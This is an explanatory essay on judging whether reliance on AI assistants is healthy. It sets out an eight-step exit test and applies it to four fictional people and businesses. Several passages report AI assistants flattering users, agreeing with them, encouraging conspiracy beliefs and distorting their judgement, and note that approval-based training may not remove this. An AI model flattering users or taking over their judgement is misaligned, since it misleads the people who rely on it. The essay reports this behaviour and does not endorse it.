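A user has to know that she could stop using the assistant. Suppose a woman would manage well with a dictionary instead, but is convinced that her business would collapse without the assistant. She keeps using it because of this mistake, so her continued use is no evidence that it is good for her. Getting through one day without it would be enough to correct her.

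She also needs something to make her consider leaving. An outage or a higher price at subscription renewal might do that, but habit won't, and neither will an assistant that agrees with her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users about how things are going, as people do in human relationships. If someone has come to believe in a conspiracy with an assistant's encouragement, a person outside the conversation will probably have to get them to consider leaving, because everything in the conversation confirms the belief.

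Neither of these would have helped the man with the late-night message. Some harms happen in one step, so protection has to come before the step or make it reversible. European law gives most online shoppers 14 days to change their minds, so they can reverse a rash purchase, but it can't undo a message to a sister. Mill argued that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. A late-night message is usually a case for a warning. The assistant could point out that the draft may end the relationship, suggest waiting until morning, or ask the man to write the first version himself.

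*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that made people think for themselves before or while seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but the process took more effort and they liked it less. If users can switch freely, some will move to an assistant that writes their messages without comment. Easy exit can therefore weaken this kind of protection, unless all companies have to build it in or users set it up for themselves.

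### How an unused exit can still protect people

Being able to leave matters even if most users never do, because it keeps their later choices open. As Taylor argued about employers, a credible threat to leave can also restrain a company even if nobody carries it out. A company often can't tell which of its customers would leave, so it has to treat all of them fairly well, including those who never would.

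That protection may not last, because an assistant's records could help a company identify the customers who can't leave. Sharma and colleagues used a model to rate reliance from transcripts. Those ratings are rough, but a less scrupulous company could use similar ones to decide who gets a discount. There is no evidence that any company does this.

The threat of users leaving also does little against faults they enjoy, such as flattery, and training may not remove those either. Companies train assistants partly on what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for this training, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often such answers appeared.

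## Applying the test to particular cases

Asking whether someone could stop using the assistant and manage without it is a quick and reasonable way to start. But an assessor who asks only this will judge some people's reliance unhealthy when it does them good, and will miss others who are losing something they value. An assessor with an hour or two can do better by working through eight steps in order.

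1. Name the task. "Answering letters from the tax office" is a task. The name of a product is a wrong answer, and so is a number of hours, because someone may use ChatGPT for ten things and be in trouble with only one of them.
2. Decide what managing without the assistant would mean, and write it down before seeing any results. The minimum is too high if it equals what the person achieves now, since then only a useless assistant could pass. It is too low if nobody could fail.
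3. Estimate the costs of switching and of stopping separately, and divide the cost of stopping into benefit forgone and ground lost. An answer that mentions only an export button or a rival's price covers switching alone.
4. Check that the fallback exists, which for a person or a service means ringing them. A neighbour nobody has asked for two years is a wrong answer, and so is an agency that does the work with the same AI.
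5. Run a trial without the assistant, if nobody could get hurt. A pass means little if the hard jobs waited until the trial was over. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers whom METR surveyed admitted keeping some tasks out of its experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. An assessor who leaves unfinished tasks out of the average throws away the most important result.
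6. Look for signs that the person can't leave, such as repeated failed attempts to quit. Tears alone don't prove it, and calm doesn't rule it out. If the assessor already knows of such signs, or of a recent crisis, the trial should not go ahead.
7. Ask what the person would endorse, now that the earlier steps have supplied the facts. A quick "I love it" is a wrong answer. The assessor's own opinion of how people ought to live is another.
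8. Choose a remedy for the failure found. The usual wrong answer is "use it less", which does nothing for someone whose tourist office has closed its German desk.

The four people and businesses below are fictional, and so are their figures.

### A developer who has never coded without AI

Kasia is 24 and repairs faults in a hotel-booking system. She has had an AI assistant since her first week at university and has never written a program without one. One week in six she is on call, and her job then requires her to get the system running again within two hours of a failure.

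Switching would be easy for her. She already sometimes uses a second assistant, and moving her instructions across would take about six hours, worth 180 euros at 30 euros an hour. She could also fully undo her reliance, because she never had the skill and so hasn't lost it. Many programmers are partly in this position. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI for work they previously couldn't do.

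Kasia's manager can't tell from her finished work how well she would do without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 people on the programming-practice site Codeforces, starts from the same problem. A programmer who lets AI replace practice can hand in the same code as one who uses it to support practice. A contest or exam that forbids AI may help to tell them apart. So the manager, with Kasia's agreement, collects twelve faults that colleagues have already solved and randomly picks six for her to tackle without AI. She fixes all six of the others within two hours using AI, but only one of the six without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would occur by chance in about 1 draw in 130.

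Kasia fails the simple test, and she should, though outages are the weaker reason. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, covers 709 disruptions relevant to developers at 17 companies over 15,600 hours, an average of about two a month per company. During OpenAI's outages, programmers released about a third fewer new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Releases rebounded on the third day, and programs that were already running traded as usual. Most teams can live with such a delay, and Kasia's second assistant would spare her much of it.

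Her bigger problem is that she can't judge the code when the assistant gets it wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that professionals, novices and people who don't program for a living were all broadly aware that AI-written code carries risks, but their ability to check and debug it depended on experience. Asking Kasia whether she checks her code wouldn't show whether she can judge it. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of the practitioners surveyed reported always or often verifying what AI wrote, but one interviewee who had built a project with unfamiliar tools could confirm only that it worked, not that the code was sound.

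A study of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban is poor evidence that the manager should take the assistant away from someone who has never worked without one. The study found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, but *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, points out that some of the programmers in it may not have been using ChatGPT before the ban.

Practice days are a better remedy, and a trial by Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, suggests how to use them. The company asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete a task with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some by hand. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the group working by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, which is what Kasia has to do at three in the morning. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference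 could easily be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may have been the ones who chose to write their own code. A quiz taken minutes later also doesn't show what anyone will remember in a year.

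Kasia could work without AI for one day a fortnight, a tenth of her working time, and ask for explanations instead of finished code when a tool is new to her. Until she improves, a senior colleague should share her on-call weeks. After six months she repeats the exercise with twelve new faults. If she still fixes only one of the six she attempts without AI, the practice isn't working, and the manager should take her off call.

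### A cook who writes Dutch through an assistant

Selvi cooks in a restaurant in Rotterdam. She speaks Dutch all day and reads it fairly well, but writes it badly. For two years an AI assistant has written all her letters, to her landlord, her daughter's school and the tax office. About four a month are official and have a deadline. Her minimum is to answer those on time, without a mistake that costs her money.

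Her fallback is a cousin who can help with two letters a month, exactly as he did before. On the monthly scale in euros, the assistant is worth 60 to her, her fallback is worth 10 now and was worth 10 then, and she needs at least 20. Stopping for a year would cost her

12 × (60 − 10) = 600

She would lose only the benefits the assistant gave her, and would be no worse off than before she used it. But she would fall below her minimum, so the simple test counts her reliance as unhealthy.

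That verdict is too harsh. Without the assistant she would go back to missing half her deadlines, and she has lost nothing she had before she started using it. The cousin reads twenty of her old letters and finds one wrong date and nothing that changed her meaning. Selvi knows that her written Dutch isn't improving, and she would rather spend her evenings with her daughter. If she had to learn to write Dutch first, she would spend hundreds of hours fixing something she doesn't regard as a problem.

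She does need reliable help with her letters. Official letters usually allow a few weeks, so a day's outage would do no harm, and a free account with a second company would cover a longer one. She should keep her reference numbers and standing facts in her own file, or export them occasionally. If both assistants disappeared at once, a translator would charge her 60 a letter. Savings of 120 would cover one month of the two letters her cousin can't do, but she couldn't afford that every month.

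The verdict would change if Selvi wanted to sit a Dutch writing exam. She would then be in much the same position as the boy with the French exercises, and having other assistants available would not help her pass. The assessor therefore has to ask about her plans before judging her reliance healthy.

### A widower and his evening companion

Martin, a 61-year-old surveyor, talks to the same AI companion for two hours every evening. Last summer he spent nine days walking in the Pyrenees with his brother, with no phone signal, and felt fine. When his daughter asks whether he could stop, he says yes and mentions the holiday.

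The holiday is weak evidence because Martin's brother was there. A fairer trial would be a wet fortnight at home in November without the assistant, with his brother knowing about it and ringing now and then. Suppose Martin completes the fortnight, goes to work as usual and rates his stress at 2 out of 5. He can stop, so he passes the simple test.

The assessor then asks how he used to spend his evenings. Three years ago he spent nine evenings a month with other people, and now he spends two. He lost three of those evenings when a friend emigrated to Canada. The other four were choir rehearsals, which he gave up because it was more comfortable to stay at home and talk to the assistant. He has never been unhappy about this on any particular evening, but he minds when he sees the numbers side by side, and says he had always meant to go back to the choir.

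So the simple test is too lenient here. He would have passed it in any of those three years, because stopping was never difficult and nothing prompted him to stop.

Whether the companion is to blame depends on how Martin spent his evenings before he installed it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews studies in which companions reduced loneliness under some conditions, and others in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and less time with other people. If Martin had already been spending only two evenings a month with others, the app would have been filling time he already spent alone, and his daughter would have much less to worry about.

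Martin should start with the choir and cut back on the companion to make time for it. Zhao and colleagues looked at why people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. More satisfying company accounted for a drop in loneliness of about 0.054 standard deviations, and more time spent socialising for about 0.025. These estimates come from separate exploratory analyses, so they can't be added together, and most of the participants, unlike Martin, used AI mainly for productivity. If the pattern holds for him, one rehearsal he enjoys may reduce his loneliness more than two evenings of polite small talk.

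He could drop one more evening every two weeks, starting with choir night, which would take him from seven evenings a week to three in eight weeks. If a freed evening stays empty, he should find something to fill it before dropping another. He doesn't have to stop completely, although some people do. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed a second time, 108 had stopped using chatbots within about a year. Heavier users were less likely to answer the second survey, so the share who stop may be lower among people like Martin.

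### A clinic that let its telephone staff go

A clinic with three doctors dismissed its two receptionists last year, and an AI phone assistant now takes its calls. The practice manager is sure the clinic could stop using it, because she and her colleagues would answer the phones themselves.

The clinic gets 90 calls a day, averaging 4 minutes each, which is six hours of talking. The manager and the nurse could spare 80 minutes between them, enough for 20 calls. That leaves 70 callers without an answer. If 1 call in 30 is urgent, there are 3 urgent calls a day, and if callers get through at random, then on average

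3 × 70/90 ≈ 2.3

of them will not reach anyone. The clinic's minimum has to be that every urgent caller speaks to a nurse within minutes, so it fails badly, and the manager could have worked this out on the back of an envelope.

Calling the possible replacements for the assistant makes exit look harder. One former receptionist has retrained as a dental nurse, and the other would come back only two days a week. The answering service the manager had in mind uses AI from the same company as the assistant.

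The test should leave the assistant running. For one morning, a temporary receptionist takes every third call while the assistant handles the rest. She needs 7 minutes a call, mostly because she doesn't know which doctor sees children or how long a blood test takes, and that information exists only in the assistant's settings.

The clinic could pay a human answering service 250 euros a month, or 3,000 a year, to stand by. If the assistant fails on four working days a year, the service would save about nine urgent calls at roughly 320 euros each, which is worth the money. The clinic should also export the assistant's rules every month into a document that a stranger could follow.

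The contract needs a notice clause too. Hiring and training a receptionist takes ten weeks, so two weeks' warning, the notice ChatGPT users got before OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o, would leave the clinic without a receptionist for eight weeks. Ninety days would be enough. The supplier should also have to hand over the call records in a form the next supplier can use.

All this protects the clinic, but the patients also depend on the phone line, and they had no say in the change. They need a way to reach a person on ordinary days, not only when the system fails.

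### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure found | Remedy | What the remedy doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The accumulated context exists nowhere else | Regular export, or a file the user keeps | A missing skill |
| One company could cut the user off | A second assistant, tried out beforehand | Faults that all the assistants share, or attachment to one model |
| Friends or colleagues have drifted away | Regular contact with people, on a fixed day | Their having moved on |
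| A skill the person needs is weak or fading | Practice days without AI, with a yearly check | Deadlines that assume AI |
| Stopping would cause distress | Tapering | Empty evenings |
| The provider can end or change the service at will | Duties to give notice and hand over records | Bankruptcy overnight |

Some people will need several of these at once. Martin, for instance, has also grown attached to a single model, which the company may retire. An export file would preserve his conversations but not the companion, so he depends on the company to handle the retirement decently.

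### Planning the end in advance

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, set out what a decent ending would involve for AI services that support people's mental health. Discontinuation effects are the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when such a service suddenly stops or gets worse. The paper includes cases of "zombie AI", its term for a service that stays online after its personality or responsiveness has changed substantially. It also separates the provider's planning from the user's preparation. A model update scheduled months ahead is as abrupt for users as a crash if the company tells nobody.

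Under their proposal, the provider would tell users when they sign up that the service may end, explain how, and get their consent to the arrangements. Before a planned ending, it would give a minimum period of notice with repeated reminders. The assistant would follow a "scaffold then fade" pattern, offering a lot of structured help at first and then less while the user learns to cope alone. Users would have some control over the pace. They could download their conversations together with a short summary of their goals, the skills they have practised and a crisis plan. They would also get a list of local services.

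People at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, would get a longer taper and earlier referral to human help. If a service has to close without time to taper, users would still get an explanation, a recap of their progress and information on where to find help. Kelly and colleagues want the basic safeguards to work without staff, because many people use these services where there are no clinicians.

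Even so, Kelly and colleagues think that continued access may be better than the best-designed ending. A patient could finish regular therapy and keep the assistant, and the therapist could get an alert if the patient seemed to be relapsing. An ending also does the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, such as those in rural areas. Their position is close to that of the insulin patient, who needs a secure supply more than the ability to stop. Someone has to pay for continued access, and Kelly and colleagues suggest subscriptions, insurers and partnerships with health services. A patient who stays for years also remains exposed to the provider's prices and updates, so a provider that promises continued access still needs a plan for ending it. The argument for continued access is weaker for Martin, because his companion app has no therapist to alert.

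The paper is a peer-reviewed opinion piece that reports no trial of the proposal, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the model "remains to be validated". Its closest evidence comes from human counselling. In one study, clients who had agreed with their counsellor to end therapy felt more prepared, while those whose counsellor imposed the ending were disappointed and worried. Kelly and colleagues also say that telling people at the start that the help is temporary could make it work less well, though they note that fewer people drop out of time-limited therapy than open-ended therapy. A provider about to retire a service could test part of the proposal by giving all its users the same notice, tapering the service for a random half, and comparing the two groups' distress a month after the end.

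Companion apps seem far from meeting this test. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed posts from five Reddit forums about these apps, reports that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending to users' relationships with their chatbots.

### Who should apply the test

| Who | Can observe | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Distress, plans, jobs put off, how life used to be | Slow decline, and effects too small to feel |
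| The employer | Deadlines, results of exercises without AI, who could cover | Secret use, and anything staff fear will count against them |
| The company that makes the assistant | Use over months, deleted and reopened accounts | The fallback, life offline, use of rival products |
| An outside auditor | Contracts, notice terms, whether the fallback picks up the phone | Feelings, and whatever the company won't show |

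The company's records are most useful when the problem appears in the conversation itself. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions in about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The low rate for software doesn't show that Kasia's reliance is healthy, because she can't repair a fault alone and a normal working chat wouldn't reveal that. Martin's provider could see that he logs in every evening, but it has no record of the choir.

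In private life, the user should apply the test, perhaps with a friend who remembers how things were before. An employer should set the minimum for work and run the exercises, but keep the results out of appraisals. The company that makes the assistant earns money when people stay, so an outsider should check any claim that its users are free to leave. For the clinic, the auditor matters most, because the manager honestly believed that she and the nurse could answer the phones.
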